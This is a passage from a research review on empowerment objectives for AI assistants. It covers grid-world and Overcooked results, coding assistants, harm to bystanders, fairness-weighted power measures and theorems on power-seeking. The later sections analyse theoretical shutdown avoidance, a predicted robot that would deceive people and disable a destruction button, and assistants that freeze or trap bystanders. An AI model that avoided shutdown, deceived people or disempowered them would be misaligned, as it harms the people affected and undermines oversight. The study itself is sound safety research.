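Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), compared this approach with the usual one, in which an assistant infers a person's goal and helps them reach it. They added human empowerment to an assistant's ordinary reward:

R = R_original + c × human empowerment,

where R_original covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much the person's control counts.

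In a grid world, a simulated person is trapped by blocks too heavy for them to move, but an assistant can move the blocks. Some assistants infer the person's goal by watching where the person tries to go. The empowerment assistant estimates how many different arrangements of the person and blocks could follow, and tries to increase that number. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in parentheses.

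| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.9) |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.4) | 100% (2.6) |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers it from every space on the grid | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% (5.2) | 100% (4.8) |

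Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither moved again. An empowerment maximizer would move the block because the block restricts the person. But it helps more slowly, and Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is better when the list of possible goals is short and correct.

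They also tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could override the player's commands. Players landed successfully 17 percent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 percent with one that also had an empowerment bonus. Both copilots earned a reward for landing at the right site, although neither could see where it was. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of adding empowerment to a task reward, not of using empowerment instead of one.

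Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the program tried ten random sequences of commands and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. This measures how controllable the lander is, regardless of whether the player or the copilot is controlling it. Players rated their control higher with the empowerment copilot (4.7 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. Some comments suggest that players gained stability but lost some control over the side thrusters.

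Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, used a simpler objective, the number of states that another agent can reach, and tested it in three environments where that agent needs help to succeed. In a deterministic world where the other agent controls its own movements, maximizing this number also maximizes its empowerment. But an assistant that only counts reachable states might carry people around without giving them control over where they go.

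### Control that people actually use

Myers, Ellis and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), replaced potential control with effective empowerment, the control that a person exercises through the actions they really take:

𝓔 = E[Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)].

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the state at that time, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead s⁺ tends to be, which is about ten steps on average when γ is 0.9. The outer E averages over what happens when the person and the assistant follow their usual policies.

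Suppose B, in the room with four exits, uses only two of them, equally often. B has 2 bits of empowerment but only 1 bit of effective empowerment. If A leaves crates in front of the two unused exits, B's empowerment falls to about 1.58 bits, while its effective empowerment stays at 1. An assistant maximizing effective empowerment therefore wouldn't waste time clearing exits that B ignores, but it would also have no reason to clear them in case B needed one in a fire.

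To estimate effective empowerment, Myers and colleagues use contrastive learning, which trains a program to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. The method works as follows:

1. Record the state, both agents' actions and a state that came later.
2. Train a neural network to give a high matching score when a later state really followed from a situation, and a low one when it comes from another recording.
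3. Train another version that doesn't see the person's action.
4. Subtract the second score from the first. Apart from a constant, the result is

log [P(later state | situation, person's action) / P(later state | situation)].

5. Use this difference as the assistant's reward, and let the assistant learn by trial and error.

If a later state is normally reached one time in eight, but one time in two after the action the person chose, the reward is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Averaged over many moments, the reward equals the mutual information in the definition. The assistant doesn't have to infer a goal or build a predictive model of the world.

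Myers and colleagues first tested the method on the grid with blocks. With two blocks, it eventually did about as well as AvE. With five or more, it did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated human trained to imitate people. The table gives average rewards in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
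|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the human put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. Following the human's lead makes the human's choice of pot matter more.

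AvE's results show that a poor estimate of someone's control can be worse than no estimate. In the cramped room, an assistant that moved at random scored more than 13 times as high as AvE's. But the experiment measures success at a shared task, and doesn't test what the assistant would do if helping left it worse off.

Myers and colleagues also prove a connection between effective empowerment and a person's average reward J:

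√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) J,

where e is about 2.718 and β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. More effective empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for average reward, although quadrupling it only doubles that minimum. The proof requires that:

- the person chooses actions at random, with better ones more likely;
- the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world;
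- the person can reach any state, given unlimited time;
- the horizon is long enough.

The theorem's hardest condition to accept is that rewards are spread evenly. This would make the seven irrelevant switches in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example as likely to matter to the person as anything else. The theorem also describes an average over many possible goals, so it can't guarantee that an assistant will help a particular person with their goal.

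### Coding assistants that stop at decisions

Some of the same researchers have since applied effective empowerment to language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained coding assistants that suggest how a program might continue. Their method, Empower, cuts off a finished program at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of each successive piece of what the programmer wrote next, and the assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.

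Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and the threshold is 0.80. The first three together have a probability of 0.84, but adding the fourth reduces it to 0.50. The assistant therefore learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The justification is that mutual information can't exceed entropy:

I(next piece; later text) ≤ H(next piece).

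If the next piece of code is easy to predict, the programmer exercises little control by writing it, so the assistant can write it and stop where the programmer has a real choice. But an unpredictable choice doesn't always give the programmer much control, because it may not affect what the program does. The training also never calculates how a suggestion changes the programmer's control, so the connection to empowerment is looser than in Overcooked.

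The training data were 4,138 programming problems with solutions written by the language model Gemma, which also acted as the programmer in one set of tests. With a small Llama model trained with Empower as its assistant, Gemma solved 17.6 percent of 554 new problems, compared with at most 7.0 percent with the alternatives. When a larger Llama model acted as the programmer, Empower still had the highest success rate, but sometimes by a small margin. With one assistant, the rate was 21.8 percent, against 19.8 percent for an untrained version limited to short suggestions. These tests compare assistants with one another, so they don't show how the programmer would have done alone.

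Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to try two assistants without knowing which was which. Fourteen preferred Empower to an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
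| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People may simply have liked seeing fewer and shorter suggestions. In the simulations, short suggestions alone did not produce the same success rate, but the study with people can't separate the two explanations. It also used only two small programming problems.

Other recent work measures whether assistants support people's control. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes tests in which a student asks for guidance but not the answer, and a model scores well if it gives only guidance. This can conflict with Empower's approach, because a beginner may need to practice writing the predictable code that an expert is glad to skip. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in real conversations with language models. It calls for assistants that "prioritize and robustly support human empowerment", and for benchmarks and randomized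 trials to test them.

### When more options are not what a person wants

Many valuable choices reduce a person's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that can travel less freely after having a child. An assistant that maximized the family's options might try to discourage them from having one. Effective empowerment partly answers this objection because it ignores options that people don't use. But a person who always does the same thing in the same situation has no effective empowerment, even if they are happy with the routine. An assistant could raise that person's score by making their choices less consistent.

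Du and colleagues saw a version of this problem in Lunar Lander, where a hovering craft has many possible futures but landing ends the game. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. They avoided this with a weight of 0.001, the best of the values they tried between 0.00001 and 10. But they chose that weight by counting successful landings by simulated pilots, which relied on knowing what a pilot wants. They suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, which could let an assistant keep options open while it is unsure of the goal and help the person commit once the goal is clear.

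Short horizons cause the opposite problem, because an assistant may protect a person's freedom now even if this leads to much greater harm later. Salge and Polani compare this to environmental laws, which restrict what people may do today to prevent long-term damage. A robot with a short horizon could stop someone from falling into a pit, but its objective would give it no reason to support such a law. The mathematics allows a longer horizon, and learned estimates like Myers and colleagues' make one more practical, but the assistant then needs reliable predictions much further ahead.

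An assistant can also be wrong about who the person is, which actions they can take and what they can perceive. Salge and Polani argue that a rough model of human movement and perception could work in many situations, whereas a list of goals has to change with each task. But one bad assumption in such a model can make an assistant fail, as with the game companion that fled from its own player. Learning from data removes some assumptions but adds others. Myers and colleagues' method requires the assistant to observe the person's actions, and assumes that both perceive the same state of the world. They warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might raise its score without helping anyone.

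Designers also have to decide whom to empower. Myers and colleagues note that someone could reverse the sign of their objective to handicap political opponents, much as Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius did to create a game villain. Yang and colleagues show that even with a positive sign, an assistant can disempower a bystander by helping its user.

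## When empowering one person disempowers another

Most of the assistants described so far served one person, and no one else nearby could lose anything as a result. Yang and colleagues' model adds a bystander who pursues their own goals in the same space as the user. The assistant learns to maximize the user's effective empowerment, and its objective leaves out the bystander.

To measure what happens to the bystander, Yang and colleagues define each person's effective empowerment over H steps as

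𝓔ᵢ(s; π) = I(Aᵢ; S_H | S₀ = s),

where Aᵢ is person i's next H actions, S_H is the state that follows them, and π is the assistant's policy. They add this up along an episode, with later moments counting for less:

Vᵢ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ 𝓔ᵢ(Sₜ; π)].

Bystander disempowerment is then the gap between a reference assistant and the trained one:

D = V_B(π_ref) − V_B(π).

The baseline is an assistant that acts at random in the same place, with the same user and bystander. If the bystander's total is 20 bits with the random assistant and 17 bits with the trained one, D is 3 bits. Any positive D counts as disempowerment. The total covers the whole episode, so many small losses can produce the same D as one large loss.

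### The tradeoff theorem

Yang and colleagues prove a condition under which D must be positive. They call an action a tradeoff if, compared with what the reference assistant would do on average in the same state, it raises the user's future total by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, with both amounts above zero. Let η be the number of extra tradeoffs that the trained assistant makes compared with the reference, with later ones counting for less. Let ε be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the trained assistant does. Then

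if η δ_B > ε, V_B(π) < V_B(π_ref).

If the assistant makes six extra tradeoffs and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit, the bystander loses at least 3 bits. If the rest of the assistant's behavior restores at most 2 bits, the net loss is at least 1 bit.

The theorem mostly adds up losses. It can't be used to predict how often tradeoffs will be available, and the user's gain δ_U isn't part of the sum. The gain only explains why an assistant trained to help the user would keep making those tradeoffs. The argument is safe only if each loss is counted once, but each loss covers the rest of the episode, so the same harm can be counted repeatedly. For example, if an assistant takes ten steps toward a doorway and then blocks it, the blocked doorway can appear as a loss at all ten steps.

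### Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues built a set of simulated rooms called Disempower-Grid to measure how often empowering one person disempowers another. Each room is a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to their own goal and get a new goal when they reach it. Neither person's reward depends on the other's. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability and estimated empowerment over a three-step horizon.

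The table compares an assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment with a goal-inference assistant, which tries to get the user to their goal. For each, it gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around the grid and move boxes next to it (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
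| Move any box without being in the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The small differences in the first row could be due to chance, but the others are too large to be. Since the two people's rewards are independent, the harm must come from the space they share.

An assistant with a body can block a narrow passage by standing in it, and it can also trap someone. In one example, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box to the right, which shut the bystander inside a hallway. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without touching the box. The assistant could have pulled the box back afterward, but its objective gave it no reason to. An assistant that can only push may be unable to undo such a move. In the example that Yang and colleagues describe, the push-only assistant helped the user less than the push-and-pull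 assistant did but harmed the bystander about as much.

An assistant outside the grid can't get in anyone's way, and it can clear a box from any position. This may be why the empowerment assistant did less harm as its abilities grew.

Freezing stops the bystander from moving for four steps. A goal-inference assistant can use it to keep the bystander out of the user's path. An empowerment assistant probably gains less from it, because the user's empowerment depends on how much room they have over the next three steps. A bystander on the far side of the grid hardly affects that, and a frozen one next to the user still takes up a tile. The assistant still has some incentive to freeze the bystander, though. In one example layout, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment did so more and more often as training went on.

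The baseline may also make the empowerment assistant in the last row look better than it is, because a random assistant freezes people too. If the random assistant picked that action one time in ten, the bystander would spend about a third of the episode frozen, and a trained assistant that seldom froze anyone would look like an improvement.

### How far the percentages generalize

The program that generates the layouts looks for a starting tile with few free neighbors, puts the user there and places boxes around it. It then keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path and rejects any layout in which the bystander can't reach their goal. So the user always starts with much to gain from having boxes moved, and the bystander starts with a clear route that could be blocked. The percentages show that disempowerment is common when one person is stuck and another isn't, but we can't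 use them to estimate how common it would be in an office, because the layouts aren't a sample of ordinary rooms.

This selection also makes the choice of baseline matter. An assistant that did nothing would leave the bystander's first route clear, whereas a random one may push a box into it. The trained assistants would probably look worse against a do-nothing baseline than against a random one.

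The estimate of empowerment is also cruder than the definition. The program tries each possible first move, lets everyone, including the assistant, move at random for the remaining steps, and records how much the first move reveals about where the person ends up. This accounts for how the assistant has arranged the boxes but not for what it is about to do. An assistant waiting beside a doorway to close it whenever the bystander approached would score as harmless until it closed the door.

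The simulated people also never adapt. A real bystander might complain, take another route or move the box back. Yang and colleagues fixed the two people's behavior to isolate the assistant's effect. This is reasonable for a first demonstration, but it leaves out most of the ways people protect themselves from one another's helpers.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is to count both people, so Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize V_U + V_B, which they call joint empowerment. They tested it on 110 versions of a single room, with the same walls and boxes but different positions for the goal and the key needed to enter it. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 versions. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box. This result is weaker evidence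 than it sounds, because all 110 versions contain the same hallway.

In those 106 versions, the joint assistant did much less harm. The paper reports that it raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, though the appendix to an earlier version of the paper lists 51 rooms with an increase, which would be 48 percent. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it was only about 2 percent higher than with a random assistant.

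Under joint empowerment, users earned significantly less reward across the 106 versions than with an assistant devoted to them alone, and bystanders earned significantly more. Yang and colleagues had expected joint empowerment to fail. They leave open whether the user's loss is a defect or a fair tradeoff, which depends on whom the assistant ought to serve.

Some of the harm could have been avoided without such a choice. When the assistant could have freed the user by stepping aside, even a tiny weight on the bystander's empowerment would have prevented the harm. An objective of V_U + λV_B with a small λ would rule out harm that gains the user nothing, while equal weights would also make the assistant spend time on the bystander that it could have spent on the user. But no value of λ prevents a large gain for one person from outweighing the complete disempowerment of another.

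### A measure that protects people with few options

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a way to combine many people's power that limits such exchanges. They start from goals instead of information. For each goal g that a person h might have, they estimate C(h,g), the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, reduced if it would take a long time. The person's individual power is

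I_h = log₂ Σ C(h,g)^ζ,

where the sum covers all the possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. The robot needs a model of how people pursue goals, but it doesn't have to guess which goal anyone has.

A person who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. Suppose someone can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes. By picking the right toss, the person can attain any one of the four outcomes with probability ½. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, which gives 0 bits. The person's empowerment would be 1 bit, because the choice of toss affects which outcomes can happen.

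Heitzig and Potham then combine everyone's power into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h),

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the measure resists inequality. If ξ is 1 and all goals are certain, each person adds 1 divided by the number of goals they can attain, and the robot tries to keep the total low. Someone with a single attainable goal adds a full 1, while someone with a thousand adds almost nothing.

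Suppose a robot can clear a whole workshop for its user by stacking everything in front of a bystander's door, or clear only part of it and leave the door free.

| Plan | User | Bystander | Sum of power | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the door | 16 goals (4 bits) | 1 goal (0 bits) | 4 bits | −0.09 |
| Leave the door free | 4 goals (2 bits) | 2 goals (1 bit) | 3 bits | 0.42 |

A robot that maximizes the sum blocks the door, while one that maximizes P leaves it free. The second robot would leave the door free even if blocking it gave the user a million goals, because the bystander's contribution alone would keep P below zero.

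This protection is weaker in a crowd. Heitzig and Potham prove that the measure won't let a robot take a person's last bit of choice in order to benefit k others who start with 1 bit each, however much they gain, provided that

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ = 1, this protection holds against only one beneficiary. Suppose three people have two options each, so their contributions add up to 1.5. If the robot removes one person's choice and gives each of the others five options, the total falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which counts as an improvement. To protect one person against a million such beneficiaries, ξ would have to be about 20. The robot would then give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power. Heitzig and Potham concede that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has certain minimal rights.

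They derive the formula from explicit requirements, including that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should count as an improvement and that adding an all-powerful person should not change the total. Two further steps combine P over time and over chance in a similarly cautious way. The fairness therefore comes from requirements the designers chose because they worry about disempowerment, not from any principle of information theory.

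The measure also accounts for human error. If people choose somewhat at random, having more options makes them more likely to pick the wrong one. An empowerment maximizer would keep adding options anyway, but Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number under their measure is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. For β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six options, and the person gets the one they want roughly 60 percent of the time.

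Some of the predicted behavior is less welcome. A robot might mislead people about one another. In a social dilemma, people who correctly expect others to defect will defect too, leaving everyone with less power, so P might rise if the robot could make them wrongly expect cooperation. The robot would also usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, because destruction would permanently end its help.

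Nobody has yet shown that the measure protects bystanders in practice. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) used an earlier version of it to train a robot in a small grid where a locked door kept a person from a goal that the robot didn't know about. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. But the grid had only one person in it, so the experiment didn't test how the robot would divide power between people.

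### From empowerment to goals

Part of the case for this measure is that empowerment can reward useless control, as with the robot that left a person in charge of seven irrelevant switches. In the November 2026 paper that contains that example, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work out exactly how empowerment and individual power are related. They connect them through a third quantity, goal revelation:

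Rev = I(goal; trajectory).

This is how much an observer would learn about the person's goal from watching what happens. With N equally likely goals, it can't exceed log₂ N bits.

They prove that

B ≤ Rev ≤ I(actions → trajectory) ≤ empowerment.

The third quantity is the information that the person's actual actions carry forward into later states. It can't exceed empowerment, which is the most that any actions could carry. Revelation can't exceed it either, because a person's goal affects the world only through what the person does. The floor B comes from individual power. If people usually attain the goal they pursue, an observer can guess the goal by looking at which one came about, so the trajectory must reveal a good deal. With c = 2^I/N, the floor is

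B = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1),

where h(c) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability c. (If c is below 1/N, the floor is zero.) In the simplest case, c is just the average chance of success.

None of these guarantees works in reverse. With the seven switches, the person has plenty of empowerment, but revelation is zero because every attempt to reach a goal fails in the same way. When the robot freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the four goals, revelation reaches its maximum of 2 bits.

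Revelation can also be high when the person never succeeds. Suppose a wheelchair has one button for the library and one for the café, and each works nine times in ten. When a button fails, the chair stays put. An observer watching the chair learns 0.9 bits about where the person wanted to go, and B is 0.53 bits. If someone swaps the wires, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets where they want to go, and B falls to zero. This result assumes that the person doesn't start pressing the other button, as a real person soon would. That assumption is more plausible for a complicated interface than for one with two buttons.

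Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states to choose from. The state with the most revelation also had the most empowerment in 58 percent of the environments and the highest floor in 42 percent. Chance alone would give 2 percent, so the measures are clearly related, but a robot's choice would often depend on which one it maximized. The environments had no irrelevant switches or swapped wires, either of which would make the measures agree less.

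A result from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues could help detect disempowerment while a system is in use. The calculation requires only how often people reach the goal they pursue and how often they would reach it by chance. If people with eight possible goals succeed half the time, compared with one time in eight by chance, the interaction must contain at least 0.60 bits of information about their goals. A fall in this figure could be a sign that users are losing control. The researchers advise against training a system on this figure, because that would corrupt the measurement.

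Their proofs cover one person at a time, so they don't settle how to weigh a user against a bystander. The proofs also depend on the list of possible goals. The helpful robot gives a person more individual power than the robot with the switches because the list contains four destinations and no switch settings. If the list also included all 128 settings of the seven switches, the person could reach any of 64 settings in three moves with the switch robot, which is 6 bits of power. With the helpful robot, they could reach any of the four destinations or keep the present setting, which is only 2.32 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a goal list can distort the measure if it divides some goals more finely than others. A designer who wants the robot to ignore the switches has to decide that nobody could care about them.

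## Does seeking options lead to benevolence or to taking power?

Heitzig and Potham's robot protects people because its designers put people's power into its objective. Some researchers hope that this won't always be necessary. An agent that seeks only its own options might look after others because it does better when they do well. The argument goes like this:

1. A capable agent values its own future options.
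2. Other agents can widen those options.
3. They widen them more when they are free and able than when they are not.
4. An agent that seeks options will therefore keep other agents free and able.

Beyond these premises, the conclusion requires that the agent gain more than it loses by keeping others free, and that no other use of the same resources would benefit it more. A shopkeeper can benefit from a busy rival who draws customers to the street, and still do better by buying the rival out.

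### Whether capable agents value options

An agent built to maximize empowerment or causal path entropy values options by design. For agents with other goals, the best-known support comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

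R is a reward function, which gives each state a number of points. V* is the most points the agent could collect from s onward, with γ setting the weight of later points, and E averages over many reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the points the agent gets just for starting in s, and the factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

Suppose each state is worth a random number of points between 0 and 1, and the agent looks very far ahead. After a permanent shutdown it can stay in only one state, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one random draw. If it can choose between two states to stay in, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three states it is 3/4.

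A fork in the road illustrates the main theorem. The left path leads to shutdown, and the right path leads to three places where the agent could stay for good. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four end states, and the best reward is on the right in 18 of them. The general proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment makes the left path best, exchanging the rewards of the shutdown state and a state on the right produces an assignment that makes the right path best, so the path with fewer end states can't be best under a majority of assignments.

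Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions give a far-sighted agent a reason to avoid shutdown. The theorem assumes that:

- the agent acts optimally in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can observe;
- the larger set of end states contains a copy of the smaller one;
- the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future;
- every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally, although real designers choose rewards for a purpose.

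A companion result covers agents with shorter horizons, but it requires symmetries that few environments have. Gaining power is also not always the best move. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast to only 2/3, yet northeast is the better move for two-thirds of random goals.

POWER also differs from empowerment. Suppose an agent picks one of two rooms for the morning and one of two for the afternoon. If the first choice fixes the second, the agent has two possible sequences of rooms, and if the choices are independent, it has four. Its empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, whether the horizon is the morning or the afternoon, because the formula covers only one future moment at a time. Its POWER is higher when the choices are independent.

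Philosophers have questioned how much such theorems show. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals make the same means useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defenses of this idea do not establish the claim that the argument for AI risk needs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea but proves that no such means, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face. For example, someone choosing between a fortune and a passport that opens every border may find that neither clearly offers more power. The paper argues that predictions of power-seeking are more reliable when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Other agents also have the most to lose in those cases.

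These criticisms don't affect an agent that seeks options for their own sake. But even if the theorem applied to every capable agent, it would concern only that agent's own options. The theorem's model has no second agent who could gain or lose power. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why this happens.

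### What a free neighbor is worth

Cases where one agent widens another's options are easy to find. For example, an agent that could reach five end states but has discovered how to reach only three has a POWER of 3/4 in practice instead of 5/6. A neighbor who knows the way to the other two could make up the difference, but adds nothing more once the agent has learned the way.

The claim that others are more useful when "free and able" combines two conditions that don't always occur together. Suppose A asks B to do things that A can't do alone, and sees the result. When B doesn't do what A asked, it chooses at random from the other things it can do.

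| B's situation | Things B can do | How often B does what A asks | What B adds to A's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined and obedient | 4 | Always | 2 bits |
| Free but poorly equipped | 4 | 90% | 1.37 bits |
| Free and well equipped | 16 | 90% | 3.14 bits |
| Well equipped and obedient | 16 | Always | 4 bits |

If confining B would also take away its tools and skills, A should leave B free, because 3.14 bits is more than 2. Skilled work may often fit this case, since it is hard to do while confined and hard to supervise. But A would gain most from a B that is both able and obedient. On this argument, then, A has a much stronger reason to preserve others' abilities than their freedom.

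If A can build a machine that does the same 16 things on command, it no longer needs B, and any space or energy B uses only leaves less for A. A much stronger agent may not need its neighbor's consent either, as when the stronger pendulum kept the weaker one down.

### Why a longer horizon may not help

Helping often lowers an agent's empowerment at first and raises it later, so an agent with a short horizon has little reason to help. A longer horizon can give it a reason, but also makes other actions with delayed benefits worthwhile. Suppose B is injured. Nursing B lowers A's empowerment by 1 bit at the start and then adds a quarter of a bit per step. Building a replacement lowers it by 5 bits at the start and then adds half a bit per step. A can do only one of them.

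| A's horizon | Net gain from nursing B | Net gain from replacing B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | −0.25 bits | −3.5 bits |
| 10 steps | 1.5 bits | 0 bits |
| 100 steps | 24 bits | 45 bits |

With these numbers, A ignores B if A's horizon is very short, helps B if the horizon is moderate, and replaces B if it is longer than 16 steps. With different numbers, helping might always be better. A longer horizon makes A consider more of the long-term effects of its choices, but those effects don't necessarily favor B.

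Uncertainty gives A a better reason for restraint, because A can't be sure what it will need later and destroying B is irreversible. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents tend not to break a vase immediately when crossing a room, because doing so would reduce their options. The same reasoning would discourage an agent from killing people it might need one day, but the agent could still keep them unharmed and out of the way.

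### When agents compete

In a project that Turner supervised, Stavrianos extended POWER to multiplayer games. A player's power is the best reward it could expect given how the others play, averaged over the goals it might have.

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors for one point, which they split if they tie. If both always play rock, either could win the whole point by switching to paper, so their total power is 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than half a point whatever they do, so their total power is 1. Stavrianos proves that whenever the total reward is fixed, the players' total power is at least as large as that reward, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium. As players improve, they stop making mistakes that others can exploit. After that, one player can gain power only if another loses it or someone starts making mistakes again.

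The theorem assumes complete conflict. If all the players have identical rewards, Stavrianos suspects that each has as much power as possible. Turner later added a warning to this work that it is a mistake to treat rewards as goals, because training with a reward changes how a system behaves without necessarily making the system pursue that reward. Theorems about ideal reward maximizers may therefore be a poor guide to trained systems.

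Harris studied cases between full agreement and full conflict, using two simulated agents on a 3-by-3 grid. The agents can share a tile, so neither can block the other. The first represents a human and learns to pursue each of many random goals while the second moves at random. The second represents an AI that learns much faster, so it then learns the best response to the human's fixed habits.

When the human and the AI always have the same goal, the human benefits from the AI's freedom. The human's power is slightly higher with the AI in the center and the human in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914). When their goals are unrelated, the human has more power if the AI is stuck in a corner, and the correlation between the two agents' power across all 81 combinations of positions is about −0.5. In this setup, their rewards need a correlation of about 0.2 before the conflict disappears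 on average. Harris concludes that agents whose final goals don't compete still tend to compete over the means to achieve them.

Much of this conflict comes from how the experiment assigns goals. Each reward depends on both agents' positions, so a typical goal for the human is partly about where the AI should stand. If each agent cared only about its own position, neither could affect the other's power, because they can pass through each other. It is plausible that agents would care about each other's positions, since people care about what others do with shared rivers and roads. But the result doesn't show that seeking options produces conflict between agents that don't. The human also can't adapt once the AI starts acting, which gives the AI a large advantage.

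Power can become concentrated even when agents share a goal. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis warn that agents trained only to maximize a shared task reward can come to depend heavily on one member. If that member fails or turns hostile, every agent's reward can collapse. Li and Dennis propose making the distribution of power an explicit part of training.

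### Making others part of the self

An agent might have a more lasting reason to protect others if it counted them as part of itself. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that agents with vulnerable, mortal bodies could come to see others this way. Polani, who helped develop empowerment, is a co-author.

In their account, the world can damage an agent's sensors, limbs or decision-making, and some states end the agent permanently. An agent that maximizes its empowerment over a long horizon will therefore try to stay alive and avoid irreversible losses. As in the numbered argument, if its survival depends on other agents, it also has a reason to keep them alive and capable.

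The paper then adds a second mechanism:

1. The agent is part of the world it models, and nothing in that world marks exactly where the agent ends.
2. The agent learns which parts of the world move predictably with its own actions. Its arm does, but a falling rock doesn't.
3. Another agent that coordinates reliably with it can pass the same test, so the agent's model of itself may expand to include that other agent.
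4. The agent then seeks empowerment for this larger self, which can include empowering the other agent.

This could in principle overcome the problem of replacement, because the other agent's options would matter as part of the agent's own. But reliable coordination is a poor test of whom to care about. An obedient servant passes it more easily than a friend who sometimes refuses, and someone who falls ill and becomes unreliable might stop counting as part of the self. Being part of a larger self also doesn't guarantee freedom or safety, since people control the hands they protect and will give up a finger to save their lives.

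Christov-Moore and colleagues outline how one might study this mechanism but report no experiment of their own. The most relevant work they cite is a simulation of two agents that both had to keep their internal condition stable to survive. An agent helped its partner only when the partner's condition was part of its own drive, not when it could merely observe that condition. This supports the last step and is evidence that perceiving another agent's need is not enough to produce help. But the experimenters built the partner's condition into the drive, so the result doesn't show that an agent would expand its self in this way unprompted.

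They also cite the agent that opened a fence for its pet, and say it acted without an explicit concern for others. But that agent's designers, too, had made the pet's movements count toward its score.

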